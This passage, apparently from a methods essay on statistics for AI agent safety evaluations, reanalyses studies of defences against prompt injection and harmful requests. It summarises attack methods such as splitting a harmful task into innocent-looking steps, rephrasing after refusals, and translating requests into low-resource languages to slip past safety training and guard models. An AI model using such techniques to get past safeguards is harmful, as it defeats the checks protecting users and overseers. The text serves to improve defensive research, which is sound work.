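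A harness is the software around a language model that controls what the model reads and which of its tool calls go through. In *EvoSafeHarness*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) generate harnesses automatically by having one model repeatedly rewrite a harness's written policy and code, using records of the attacks that got through and the legitimate tasks that failed. They searched for a separate harness for each of 15 cells, which combine five models with three settings: a computer's file system, finance and telecom customer service. They then tested each harness on 30 ordinary user tasks and 70 attacks that the search had not used. Half the attacks were injections and half were harmful user requests.

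Every attack ran with and without the harness, so the comparisons are matched. The table gives 7 of the 15 cells, with 95% Wilson intervals. "Stopped" counts attacks that succeeded only without the harness, and "new" counts those that succeeded only with it. The last column gives the newly calculated chance that a random 40 of the 70 attacks would have produced a significant result in the exact McNemar test.

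| Cell | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, harness | Stopped / new | Exact p-value | Chance of significance with 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telecom | 72.9% (61.5% to 81.9%) | 1.4% (0.3% to 7.7%) | 50 / 0 | below 0.0001 | over 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, file system | 78.6% (67.6% to 86.6%) | 44.3% (33.2% to 55.9%) | 26 / 2 | below 0.0001 | over 99% |
| Kimi-K2.5, finance | 38.6% (28.0% to 50.3%) | 10.0% (4.9% to 19.2%) | 22 / 2 | below 0.0001 | 97% |
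| GLM-5, finance | 21.4% (13.4% to 32.4%) | 10.0% (4.9% to 19.2%) | 10 / 2 | 0.039 | 16% |
| Sonnet 4.6, file system | 10.0% (4.9% to 19.2%) | 0% (0% to 5.2%) | 7 / 0 | 0.016 | 11% |
| Sonnet 4.6, finance | 2.9% (0.8% to 9.8%) | 1.4% (0.3% to 7.7%) | 1 / 0 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, telecom | 1.4% (0.3% to 7.7%) | 1.4% (0.3% to 7.7%) | 1 / 1 | 1.00 | 0% |

In the eight cells not shown, the p-value is below one in ten million. The drop is therefore significant at the 5% level in 13 of the 15 cells. In 11 of those 13, the two Wilson intervals don't overlap. In the other two, GLM-5 in finance and Sonnet 4.6 in the file system, the intervals overlap but the difference is significant in the matched test.

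Those two results also lose significance after adjustment for the 15 comparisons, which Li and colleagues did not make. Under Holm's method, the Sonnet file-system result would need a p-value of 0.0125 or less but has 0.016, and the GLM-5 result fails too. The 11 cells that remain significant all show drops of more than 28 percentage points, large enough that they would almost certainly have been significant with forty attacks.

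The remaining two cells could not have shown a benefit from the harness, because almost no attacks succeeded even without a defence. Against Sonnet 4.6, two of the seventy attacks succeeded in finance and one in telecom.

Li and colleagues also pool all the cells. The harnesses stopped 385 attacks and let through 11 new ones, for a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁸. They calculate this as if the 1,050 results were independent, but the results come from 210 attacks that each ran on five models. The correct p-value is larger, but the difference between 385 and 11 is big enough to show clearly that the harnesses helped.

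A bigger uncertainty is whether another run of the search would produce an equally good harness. Li and colleagues point out that their intervals leave out this variation, and their experiments suggest that it is large. For Kimi-K2.5 in finance, they repeated the search with four other models as the designer. The best harness let through 1 of the 70 attacks, and the two worst each let through 16. The Wilson intervals are 0.3% to 7.7% and 14.6% to 34.0%, so each describes one finished harness rather than what the method achieves in general.

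The results would also have been misleading if Li and colleagues had tested each harness on the tasks that guided its search. In one experiment they removed a reviewing step, in which a separate model rejects rules that depend on superficial details such as file names. In the file-system setting, the harness found without the reviewer scored higher on the search tasks (45 against 35, where the score is utility minus attack success). On new tasks it scored 50.5 and the reviewed harness scored 81.4, a reversal that no confidence interval computed on the search tasks could have revealed.

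### Ranking defences that both work

Suppose that 1 of 40 attacks succeeds against defence A and 4 of the same 40 succeed against defence B. The rates are 2.5% and 10%, so someone could report that A is four times as secure. If the attack that beat A also beat B, then three attacks beat only B and none beat only A, which gives an exact p-value of 0.25. If it did not, then four beat only B and one beat only A, and the p-value is 0.375. Even in the first case, Newcombe's interval for B's rate minus A's runs from −1.7 to 19.7 percentage points, so B could be slightly better than A or far worse.

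A task pair can be discordant only if the attack succeeds against at least one of the defences. If one attack succeeds against one defence and four succeed against the other, there are at most five discordant pairs, one fewer than the exact test needs. In general, if two defences each let through five or fewer of forty attacks, the exact test can't find a significant difference between them, whichever attacks succeed. Better defences are therefore harder to rank. In one of the tests by Li and colleagues, on AgentDojo with the model GLM-5.2, the attack success rate was 0.0% for all four defences and also for the undefended agent, so those attacks could not show that any of the defences had an effect.

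More trials help, but an overall rate can then hide differences that matter. Li and colleagues compare their harnesses with Progent, which works out from the user's request which tool calls the agent needs and blocks the rest. Their published rates correspond to these counts over all five models:

| Setting | Successful attacks of 350: no defence | Progent | EvoSafeHarness | Utility: Progent | Utility: EvoSafeHarness |
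|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 201 | 15 | 57 | 42.7% | 76.0% |
| Finance | 129 | 20 | 41 | 56.0% | 84.6% |
| Telecom | 149 | 75 | 7 | 70.7% | 78.6% |
| All | 479 | 110 | 105 | 56.4% | 79.8% |

Overall, 110 and 105 successes in 1,050 trials give no reason to prefer either defence on security. But Progent let through far fewer attacks in the file system and far more in telecom, and both gaps are too large to be chance. The case for EvoSafeHarness is strong because it provides about the same overall security while the agent completes many more tasks. A company that runs only file-system agents and cares mostly about security might still choose Progent. Li and colleagues publish discordant counts only for the comparison with no defence, so readers cannot run matched tests between the defences.

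If two defences both resist every attack, they can be ranked only by utility. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, compare their system, ELBA, with an earlier defence, CaMeL. In ELBA, the agent acts by writing short Haskell programs, which a type checker can reject before they run. CaMeL has one model plan the actions and another, without access to tools, read the untrusted data. Both systems can also enforce policies on where data may flow. On AgentDojo's Slack environment, both resisted every attack with all four models tested, even with these policies switched off.

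Zhou and colleagues report Newcombe intervals for the difference in completed tasks. The rows below cover two of the four models, and "under attack" refers to attacks that use the plainest of three injection styles.

| Model and policies | Condition | ELBA | CaMeL | 95% interval for the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, policies on | No attack | 9 of 21 | 6 of 21 | −7.4 to 34.1 |
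| Opus 4.8, policies on | Under attack | 49 of 105 | 30 of 105 | 9.9 to 25.8 |
| GPT-5.4, policies on | No attack | 10 of 21 | 5 of 21 | 2.9 to 41.8 |
| GPT-5.4, policies on | Under attack | 51 of 105 | 23 of 105 | 17.4 to 35.3 |
| GPT-5.4, policies off | No attack | 16 of 21 | 17 of 21 | −24.0 to 14.5 |
| GPT-5.4, policies off | Under attack | 84 of 105 | 82 of 105 | −5.5 to 9.3 |

Without attacks, the intervals are about 40 points wide, and all but one include zero. The exception, for GPT-5.4 with policies on, matches the interval the method gives when five tasks change in ELBA's favour and none against it. The exact McNemar p-value for that split is 0.0625, so whether the result is significant depends on the choice of test.

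The intervals for runs under attack are less than half as wide as those for runs without attacks, and with policies on they show a clear advantage for ELBA. But much of the extra precision may be illusory, because the Newcombe formula treats the 105 results as independent. The 105 pairs are the same 21 user tasks, each combined with five injection tasks. Since none of the attacks succeeded, the agent was in effect attempting the same 21 tasks five times with different distracting text.

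In the worst case, the difference between the two systems would be the same in all five attempts at a task, and the intervals would be √5 (about 2.2) times as wide. With policies on, the GPT-5.4 interval would still exclude zero and the Opus 4.8 interval would just reach zero. ELBA's advantage with policies on is therefore probably real, but its size is much less certain than it appears in the table.

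### Small datasets and shifting subsets

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that noise at several stages of safety testing can make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly. Commonly used sets of harmful prompts have only 100 to 500 entries. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%. The uncertainty about real use is probably greater, because real prompts may differ from the benchmark's.

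Researchers often test on a subset of a dataset to save computation. Beyer and colleagues cite papers that used 40, 50, 100 and 159 prompts. The paper that used 40 is an earlier one by four of the same authors. Many papers explain their selection poorly or not at all. Some researchers deliberately keep the harder prompts, so rates from two papers may not estimate the same quantity, as with the AgentDojo subsets. To compare a new defence fairly, the next team has to rerun the old ones on its own subset. Beyer and colleagues conclude that subsampling saves each team money but raises the total cost to the field. They recommend running the full dataset or, if that is too expensive, a fixed subset that the dataset's creators define.

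Beyer and colleagues illustrate the problem with a claim about OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason before it answers. OpenAI's researchers reported that such models resist harmful requests better and wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones. Beyer and colleagues estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a published graph.

| Test | o1 correct | Claude 3.5 Sonnet correct | Unmatched p-value |
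|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests (StrongREJECT) | 274 of 313 | 247 of 313 | 0.004 |
| Answering harmless requests (XSTest) | 232 of 250 | 222 of 250 | 0.12 |

A claim that one defence is better on both measures requires both differences to be significant, and the second is not. When people, rather than an automated judge, scored the harmful requests, the rates were 92% and 90%, and the first difference was no longer significant (p = 0.38). Beyer and colleagues add that OpenAI's larger internal datasets do support the original conclusion.

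Their own test may be too pessimistic, though, because it treats the two models' results as independent samples when both models answered the same prompts. The 10-prompt difference on XSTest could come from a split of anything between 10–0 and 28–18 on the prompts where their results differed, with exact p-values from 0.002 to about 0.18. The graph doesn't show which split occurred. A set of 250 prompts might have been large enough if OpenAI had published the result for each one.

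Beyer and colleagues also set out the case for small datasets. Strong attacks can need hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, so larger datasets would exclude many academic groups and slow down research. They acknowledge that a small sample is enough when the effect is large, and cite a study that showed very high attack success rates with only 50 prompts. In the EvoSafeHarness results, forty attacks would have been enough to show that most of the harnesses worked, but are too few to rank two good ones.

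### Claims that a defence costs no utility

A defence that makes an agent refuse everything stops every attack, so authors usually also claim that their defence preserves utility. Their evidence is usually that utility with and without the defence doesn't differ significantly. This is weak evidence, because a smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference. An evaluator who ran only ten tasks could easily find no significant difference even if the defence greatly reduced utility.

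Suppose an agent attempts forty user tasks with and without a defence and completes the same number each time. Two tasks succeed only with the defence, and two only without it. The p-value is 1, the highest possible, but the standard error of the difference is 5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with a true loss of 8 points in the completion rate.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the person who claims that nothing changed. The evaluator first chooses a margin δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. The starting assumption is that the true difference Δ lies outside the margin, and the data must show otherwise. The standard procedure, which Schuirmann published in 1987, uses two one-sided tests at the 5% level:

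- The first test assumes that utility fell by at least δ, and rejects this if (D + δ)/SE is above 1.645.
- The second test assumes that utility rose by at least δ, and rejects this if (D − δ)/SE is below −1.645.

Here D is the observed difference and SE is its standard error. If both tests reject, which happens exactly when the 90% interval, D ± 1.645 × SE, lies entirely between −δ and +δ, the evaluator may claim equivalence within δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test is one-sided at the 5% level. Running two tests doesn't raise the risk of a false claim above 5%, because Δ can't be both below −δ and above +δ, so at most one test can reject wrongly, and a false claim requires that wrong rejection.

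To show only that a defence does not harm utility, the evaluator can drop the second test, because a gain is not a problem. The remaining test is called a non-inferiority test.

The margin has to be based on how the defence will be used. A company might accept a ten-point loss of utility from a defence that stops most attacks, but only a two-point loss from a minor improvement to an existing defence. As with one-sided bounds, the evaluator must set the margin before seeing the results.

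A five-point margin corresponds to two tasks in forty. In the example above, the 90% interval is −8.2 to 8.2 points, so the claim fails. It also fails if only one task changes in each direction (−5.8 to 5.8 points), or if one task is lost and none gained (the interval extends to a loss of 6.6 points). The formula supports a five-point margin only if the outcomes match in all forty pairs. The estimated standard error is then zero, the same fault that makes the Wald interval useless after zero successes. Even with forty matching pairs, the exact one-sided bound shows that the defence could still break up to 7.2% of user tasks, lowering utility by up to 7.2 points.

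If a defence changes the outcome of 10% of tasks, half for the better and half for the worse, an evaluator needs about 340 tasks for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within five percentage points. A non-inferiority test with the same margin needs about 250. AgentDojo has only 97 user tasks. With forty tasks, the smallest equivalence margin the evaluator could expect to support is about 15 points.

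Gan, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, used this kind of test to examine whether further training by reinforcement learning improved a web-browsing agent. They compared each trained version with the original on 55 matched episodes (11 tasks with five random variations each). Four of the five best versions passed a test for equivalence within five points, and one of these matched the original on every episode. Any interval based on resampling that version's episodes has zero width and would pass at any margin, but the exact bound for 55 unchanged episodes is 5.3%. Even this result therefore does not quite rule out a five-point loss, before any allowance for episodes that share a task. It is stronger evidence that the training brought no large gain, which is Gan and colleagues' main conclusion.

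The EvoSafeHarness paper has only 30 user tasks per cell. Li and colleagues note that the Wilson intervals for utility with and without the harness overlap in all 15 cells, and conclude that the loss of utility in each cell is "within sampling noise". But with 30 tasks, the intervals can overlap even when the loss is large. If an agent completed 27 tasks without a defence and 18 with it, the intervals would be 74.4% to 96.5% and 42.3% to 75.4%. These overlap, although utility fell by 30 percentage points. If the agent lost nine tasks and gained none, a paired test would give a p-value of 0.004.

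None of the 15 cells could have passed an equivalence test with a five-point margin. Even if all 30 outcomes had been the same with and without the harness, the exact upper bound on the loss would be 9.5 points, and the actual outcomes did differ. Qwen3.7-plus completed 26 file-system tasks without its harness and 21 with it. The exact p-value for that drop is between 0.06 and 0.27, depending on how the discordant tasks split. The drop isn't significant, but a loss of five tasks in 30 doesn't suggest that performance stayed the same.

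Pooling the cells gives more information. Average utility fell from 83.1% to 79.8%, a loss of 3.3 points over about 450 results. Li and colleagues don't report how many individual outcomes changed, but given the totals for each cell, at least about 40 must have. Even at that minimum, the 90% interval for the loss extends just past five points, and allowing for the tasks shared by the five models would widen it. The data therefore don't establish that the average loss is below five points, though they would probably establish that it is below ten.

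The average also combines unlike results. In the file system, all five models completed fewer tasks with their harnesses, and the average loss was 9.3 points. But in finance, Kimi-K2.5 went from 18 completed tasks to 25. Without that cell, the average loss would be about five points. A small average loss, probably larger for file-system agents, would describe these data better than noise alone.

These intervals describe only the attacks that the evaluator sampled. Attacks can succeed much more often when the attacker adapts, as *AutoDojo* found for many existing defences.

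## Claims that safety differs between languages

An attacker can easily adapt by writing in another language, because most safety benchmarks are in English. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Gaikwad used a translation model to translate 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark into five languages, and another small model, Llama-Guard-3-1B, to label every answer safe or unsafe. The results exclude 25 requests for copyrighted text, which leaves 75 requests per language.

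| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 | Wilson interval | Exact McNemar p-value against English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0% to 4.9% | |
| Tagalog | 5 | 2.9% to 14.7% | 0.063 |
| Hindi | 7 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.016 |
| Yoruba | 7 | 4.6% to 18.0% | 0.016 |
| Swahili | 8 | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.008 |
| Bengali | 8 | 5.5% to 19.7% | 0.008 |

Every request ran in all six languages, so the comparison is matched. The paper gives only totals, but English had no unsafe answers, which is enough to work out the splits. Each of the eight requests with an unsafe answer in Swahili must have had a safe one in English, so the split is 8–0. Four of the five other languages differ significantly from English, even after Holm's adjustment for five comparisons, but Tagalog, with a 5–0 split, does not.

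Forty requests would usually have been too few to show any of this. The exact test needs at least a 6–0 split to reach significance, and at a true rate of 8 in 75, forty requests produce six or more unsafe answers only 25% of the time. The chance is 17% at the rate for Hindi and Yoruba, and 5% at the rate for Tagalog.

### Counting the same requests five times

Gaikwad treats a pooled comparison as the strongest result. In the five other languages, 35 of 375 answers were unsafe, compared with none of 75 in English. A one-sided Fisher test gives a p-value of 0.0013, but it assumes 450 independent answers, and there are only 75 different requests. The 35 unsafe answers could come from anywhere between eight and 35 requests, and Gaikwad doesn't report how many.

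A test that shuffles the language labels within each request avoids the problem. If language made no difference, each request's unsafe answers would be equally likely to fall in any of the six languages. For a request with k unsafe answers, the chance that the English answer is not among them is 1 − k/6. Multiplying these chances over all requests gives the one-sided p-value.

If the 35 unsafe answers belong to 35 different requests, the p-value is (5/6)³⁵ = 0.0017. If some requests have several unsafe answers, the p-value is smaller, and with only eight requests it could be about 0.00001. The pooled conclusion therefore holds however the unsafe answers are spread across requests, because every request also has an English answer to compare with.

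The labels are a bigger worry. Suppose Llama-Guard wrongly marked 10% of safe Swahili answers as unsafe and made no such mistakes in English. A model that gave only safe answers in both languages would be recorded as giving seven or eight unsafe answers in Swahili and none in English, which is almost exactly the observed result. Gaikwad acknowledges that nobody checked the classifier and that no Yoruba speaker read the Yoruba answers. Speakers of the five languages could resolve most of the doubt about the labels by reading the 35 flagged answers.

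Excluding the copyright requests also favours the paper's thesis. The model could recite English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba, so Gaikwad reasonably concluded that these requests measured ability. But Gaikwad seems to have made the decision after looking at the results, and the excluded requests would probably have added unsafe answers in English.

### Agents attacked in seven languages

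Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful to a Fault*, found that agents were not consistently less safe in other languages than in English. To simulate a malicious user, they had one model break a harmful task into innocent-looking steps and another talk the agent through them, rephrasing whenever the agent refused. They tested three agents in English, Chinese, French, Ukrainian, Hindi, Urdu and Telugu, using 44 harmful tasks in four wordings each (176 prompts) and up to ten strategies per prompt.

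The comparison between languages uses a hazard ratio, which is the hazard in one language divided by the hazard in English. The hazard is the chance that the next strategy succeeds, given that all the earlier ones failed. A ratio above 1 means that the agent is easier to attack in that language than in English. The statistical model compares languages within the same harmful task, so this is also a matched design.

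Five of the 18 intervals exclude 1. Gemini 3 Flash was easier to attack in French (1.04 to 1.64), Ukrainian (1.11 to 1.79) and Urdu (1.18 to 2.08). Qwen3-Next was harder to attack in Hindi (0.62 to 0.98) and Telugu (0.44 to 0.74). GPT-5.1 showed no significant differences. Converting the intervals to approximate p-values and applying Holm's adjustment leaves two significant results, Urdu on Gemini and Telugu on Qwen. These two languages have the least available training data of any in the study, and they differ from English in opposite directions.

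This is good evidence against a general rule that agents are less safe in such languages, but weaker evidence that language hardly matters. The interval for Hindi on GPT-5.1 runs from 0.98 to 1.95, so the hazard could be nearly double the English one.

### Translating only the user's request

An agent handles text from several sources, and "tested in Swahili" can mean that any of them was in Swahili. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* translates only the user's request. The tool calls, documents and correct verdicts stay the same, so if a guard's verdict changes, the cause must be the translated request or the guard's own randomness.

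To measure how often verdicts changed at random, the researchers also ran a placebo that changed only a few spaces in the English request. TS-Guard, a guard built for agents, changed 9.3% of its verdicts when the request was in Turkish and 4.5% under the placebo. Without the placebo, an evaluator would have attributed about twice as many changes to Turkish as it probably caused. A second control, six English rewordings, changed fewer of the guards' verdicts than translation did.

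Net of the placebo rate, the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts in French, 3.1% in Turkish and 4.4% in Amharic. The strongest guard, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed none in any language. It also gave the same verdicts when the researchers withheld the request, so its stability is little evidence of how well it handles Amharic.

Of 77 combinations of guard and language, 39 had a significant shift in the share of attacks caught or of harmless steps blocked. If language had no effect, two tests per combination would produce about seven or eight such combinations by chance. A shift can also be an improvement. For example, ShieldAgent wrongly blocked fewer harmless steps in every other language than in English, and its detection of attacks did not change significantly.

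The count of 39 is probably too high. The bootstrap treats the 589 recorded runs as clusters, but the researchers translated only 58 instructions, and they acknowledge that their intervals are likely too narrow. For a single request for a hotel in Paris, the share of 26 steps that TS-Guard blocked rose from 12% to 92% in Turkish. If those steps were all harmless, that instruction would account for about 2.4 points of the 2.8-point rise in TS-Guard's false alarms. Translating it differently might have removed most of the effect.

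### A gap between English and Kurdish

*AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) varies the language of the injected attack instead. Its system adds fake tools and credentials to the agent's environment and raises an alarm if the agent touches one or calls a tool with a value that isn't on an approved list. Rassul and Rashid ran 512 attacks per model in English, Kurdish, Arabic and a mixture of English and Kurdish.

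On GPT-4o-mini, the system raised an alarm in 45.3% of English attacks and 34.4% of Kurdish ones. Rassul and Rashid report this gap as 6.4 percentage points, but their rates differ by 10.9. For GPT-5-mini they report a gap of 5.2 points, but the rates differ by 3.1. Assuming each language had a quarter of the runs, an unmatched test of the 10.9-point gap gives a p-value of about 0.07.

The paper also reports a significant gap (p = 0.018) from a repeated experiment in two of the four environments. In a standard test of two independent proportions, that p-value and the published effect size imply about 94 trials per language, which would fit 32 attacks run three times each. If the three runs of each attack always had the same outcome, the p-value would be about 0.17. The paper found no significant gap on the other three models.

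A gap in alarms is also hard to interpret. The system can respond only when the agent acts on an attack, and the agents did not act on most attacks. A lower alarm rate in Kurdish could mean that the system missed more attacks, or that GPT-4o-mini acted on fewer, which would make the agent safer in Kurdish. To tell these apart, a reader would need to know how many attacks succeeded in each language and how many of those the system caught.

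### Joint tests by national institutes

Government AI safety institutes from several countries have run larger tests with native speakers. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, tested two open chat models in ten languages, with up to 699 prompts per language. Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safety was generally slightly worse in other languages than in English, but within about 10 to 15% of it. On privacy, however, safety was worse in English than in other languages.

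The institutes' exercise on agents tested two anonymous models on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, report pass rates from about 33% to 57% for Model A and from about 14% to 35% for Model B. Overall, Model A did better in English than in other languages, but Model B did not, and the order of languages was not consistent across types of risk. They warn that the samples are small and that each result comes from a single run.

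In both exercises, automated judges also disagreed with human annotators. In the chat test, the judge disagreed on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 10.6% of Mandarin answers. In the agent test, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%. The differences Gaikwad found are 7 to 11 points, so judge errors of this size could easily create or hide them. The direction of the errors is uncertain, since the judges in the agent test were usually more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin.

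### How identical languages form a ranking

Random variation alone will put languages in an order. Suppose an agent has a true attack success rate of 20% in each of six languages, and an evaluator runs forty independent trials in each. The standard error of each rate is

√(0.2 × 0.8/40) = 6.3 points

On average, the highest of six draws from a normal distribution is 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, and the lowest is equally far below it. The expected gap between the highest and lowest rates is therefore 2.53 × 6.3 = 16 points. A typical table would show about 12% for the "safest" language and 28% for the "weakest". If the evaluator repeated the test, the same language would come last about one time in six.

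For six such cells, the range must exceed about 25 points to be significant at the 5% level. Sharing task pairs across languages reduces the expected range, from 16 points to 11 if the outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 between languages.

The same calculation helps interpret the published spreads. The last column assumes that the languages have the same true rate and the trials are independent, with Rassul and Rashid's runs divided equally among the languages.

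| Study | Languages | Trials per language | Observed range | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaikwad, without English | 5 | 75 | 4 points | 8 points |
| Rassul and Rashid, GPT-4o-mini | 4 | 128 | 12.5 points | 9 points |
| Seah and colleagues, Model A | 9 | 156 | 24 points | 12 points |
| Seah and colleagues, Model B | 9 | 156 | 21 points | 10 points |

Gaikwad's data do not support ranking Swahili below Tagalog, though both look worse than English. The spread on GPT-4o-mini would be ordinary for independent trials but might be unusual if outcomes were strongly correlated. Chance would produce spreads as wide as those in the joint exercise less than 1% of the time, so something differed between those languages, though not necessarily the agents' safety.

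Comparing one language with the best of the others also exaggerates differences. On privacy, Vij and colleagues found that English was about 8 points below the best other language for one model and 14 points below for the other. With 148 privacy prompts and a true rate of 80% in every language, the best of nine others would be about 5 points above English by chance. The 8-point gap is therefore unremarkable, but the 14-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. A partially pooled model, described earlier, reduces this exaggeration.

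### Translation and comprehension

A real difference between cells can come from the translation. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, measured this effect on ordinary ability by machine-translating a benchmark of everyday assistant tasks, such as managing email and calendars, into ten languages. All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points when a task counted as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

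One task asked the agent to find events whose titles begin with "Research". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions mistranslated "titles" as job titles. Claude Opus 4.7 solved the task in all three attempts in English and Indonesian, and never in the other three languages. A matched test would count this difference as evidence about the agent, even though the mistranslation had changed the task.

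To separate the causes, Caciolai and colleagues had a language model compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task, and then reweighted the sample to represent all such failures. For Claude Opus 4.7, they attribute the gap as follows:

| Cause | Share of the gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The agent failed a fair task | 55.4% | 50.3% to 60.7% |
| The translation was defective | 34.5% | 29.5% to 39.1% |
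| The automatic checker rejected correct work | 10.1% | 7.1% to 13.5% |

Human annotators agreed with the attribution in 128 of 140 cases. Defective translations made only 6.4% of all the task and language combinations unsolvable, yet they caused about a third of the gap. Their effect is so large because an agent fails an unsolvable task on every attempt, while its own mistakes often occur on only some attempts. Running the same translated tasks again therefore can't remove the bias. The shares may be quite different in a safety test, and nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown for one.

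Even an accurate translation can change what a prompt tests. In the chat exercise, Canadian annotators judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, so a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested copyright violation, because the poem's copyright has expired in Canada. Agent tasks are harder still to translate, because a name in the user's request must match the name in the tool. Seah and colleagues found mismatches that made some tools fail. Different institutes also annotated different languages, so a strict group of annotators could make its language look unsafe.

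Poor comprehension can raise or lower the attack success rate. An agent may fail to recognise a harmful request in Telugu, which makes it less safe. But it may also be unable to carry out the request, which lowers the attack success rate without making the agent more cautious. Talokar and colleagues found something like this behind Qwen3-Next's low hazard in Hindi and Telugu. The agent did much of the harmful work but often used its tools badly, so the results didn't satisfy the attacker's step and the attack didn't count as a success.

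In the joint exercise on agents, by contrast, incompetence lowers the score. Refusing a harmless task counts as a failure, and on some kinds of task, so does being unable to call the right tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in an execution failure. A low pass rate in Kiswahili could therefore mean that the agent leaked data, or only that it couldn't finish the tasks.

An evaluator can check comprehension by running harmless tasks in each language. Talokar and colleagues did this and describe the agents' ability as similar across languages. Most of the scores support that description, but GPT-5.1 scored 69.6 in French and 77.8 in English, with margins of error of 4.6 and 4.1 points. The gap is statistically significant on its own, though not after adjustment for all 18 comparisons with English. French is a high-resource language, so the usual assumption that comprehension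 fails in low-resource languages may be a poor guide.

People also checked the judges. The judge that decided whether a step was complete had 99% precision and 94% recall. The check covered 260 samples across seven languages, an average of 37 per language. It rules out a judge that is bad in every language, but it could miss one that is somewhat worse in Telugu.

### Whether a defence weakens in one language

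To find out whether a defence works less well in Swahili than in English, an evaluator has to estimate the interaction. Let p₁ and p₂ be the attack success rates in English without and with the defence, and p₃ and p₄ the same rates in Swahili. The interaction is

I = (p₁ − p₂) − (p₃ − p₄)

It is positive if the defence removes more percentage points in English. The variances of independent cells add up whether the rates enter with a plus or a minus sign, so with n trials in each cell,

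SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) + p₃(1 − p₃) + p₄(1 − p₄)]/n)

When all four rates are near 50% and n is 40 per cell, the standard error of the interaction is √(4 × 0.25/40) = 15.8 points. The minimum detectable interaction at 80% power is 2.80 times that, or 44 points. If a defence halved successful attacks in English and did almost nothing in Swahili, the difference could easily go undetected.

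If the evaluator runs the same forty task pairs in all four cells, each pair gets its own interaction score, from −2 to 2, and the standard error comes from the variation in those scores. With a correlation of 0.5 between every two cells, the minimum detectable interaction falls from 44 to 31 points. At low rates, the standard error is smaller, but there is also less room for an effect. With rates near 10%, the formula for independent cells gives a minimum of 27 points, which is larger than the attack success rates themselves.

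Evaluators often test the defence separately in each language instead of testing whether its effect differs between them. Suppose 20 of 40 attacks succeed in each language without the defence, and the defence lowers the count to 4 in English and 12 in Swahili. If the cells are independent, the p-value is below 0.0001 for the drop in English and 0.06 for the drop in Swahili. The interaction, which is the difference between the two drops, is 20 percentage points with a standard error of 14 and a p-value of 0.16. The data therefore suggest that the defence is weaker in Swahili but do not establish it, and they do not justify the claim that it works only in English.

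Whether a defence works less well in one language can also depend on the scale. If it lowers the attack success rate from 40% to 10% in English and from 20% to 5% in Swahili, the reduction is 30 percentage points in English and 15 in Swahili, but in both languages the defence stops three quarters of the attacks that would have succeeded. An evaluator should say whether "works less well" refers to points, proportions or log-odds, preferably before seeing the data.

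Talokar and colleagues report results for three defences in all seven languages, with Qwen3-Next as the agent. They give each result as the percentage change in a score for how much of each harmful task the agent carried out.

| Defence | English | Chinese | French | Ukrainian | Hindi | Urdu | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (input classifier) | −3.8 | −2.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0 |
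| OpenAI moderation filter | −12.5 | −12.0 | −17.2 | −10.8 | −7.7 | −7.1 | −2.4 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | −38.9 | −38.2 | −34.8 | −33.3 | −40.5 | −38.9 | −36.7 |

The moderation filter appears to have less effect in the three South Asian languages, and almost none in Telugu. The table has no intervals, but the uncertainty can be roughly estimated. The undefended English score was 67.8, with a margin of error of 4.5 points. If the undefended Telugu score was similar, the filter lowered the score by about 8.5 points in English and 1.6 in Telugu, a difference of about 7 points. If all four scores are equally noisy, the margin of error for that difference is 9 points when the cells are independent and about 6 when they have a correlation of 0.5. The difference may or may not be statistically significant, and Telugu is also the most extreme of six languages. The result deserves a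 follow-up test on new prompts.

The safety instructions show no such pattern. Their effect varies by about 5 points between languages, less than the roughly 6 points expected by chance if the effect were the same in every language, under the same assumption of correlated cells. Prompt Guard had so little effect in English that its effect could hardly be smaller in other languages.

Some interactions are large enough to detect with forty prompts. Rassul and Rashid also tested a classifier from the company ProtectAI that scans text for injections. It flagged 2.1% of harmless English prompts, 75.0% of harmless Arabic ones and 97.5% of harmless Kurdish ones. These percentages fit 2 of 97, 30 of 40 and 39 of 40 prompts, and the three sample sizes add up to the paper's total of 177. The Wilson interval is 0.6% to 7.2% for English and 87.1% to 99.6% for Kurdish, so sampling error can't plausibly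 explain the difference.

The same classifier flagged nearly all Kurdish text, harmful or not. A test using only attacks would have made it look better in Kurdish, where it caught 97.6% of them, than in English, where it caught 44.6%.

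## What to report, and how many task pairs a claim needs

Forty harmless Kurdish prompts are enough to show that a classifier flags nearly everything written in Kurdish. Most differences in a grid of languages and defences are much smaller, so some researchers with small cells report a rate for each cell but draw no conclusion from any single one.

### The case for description only

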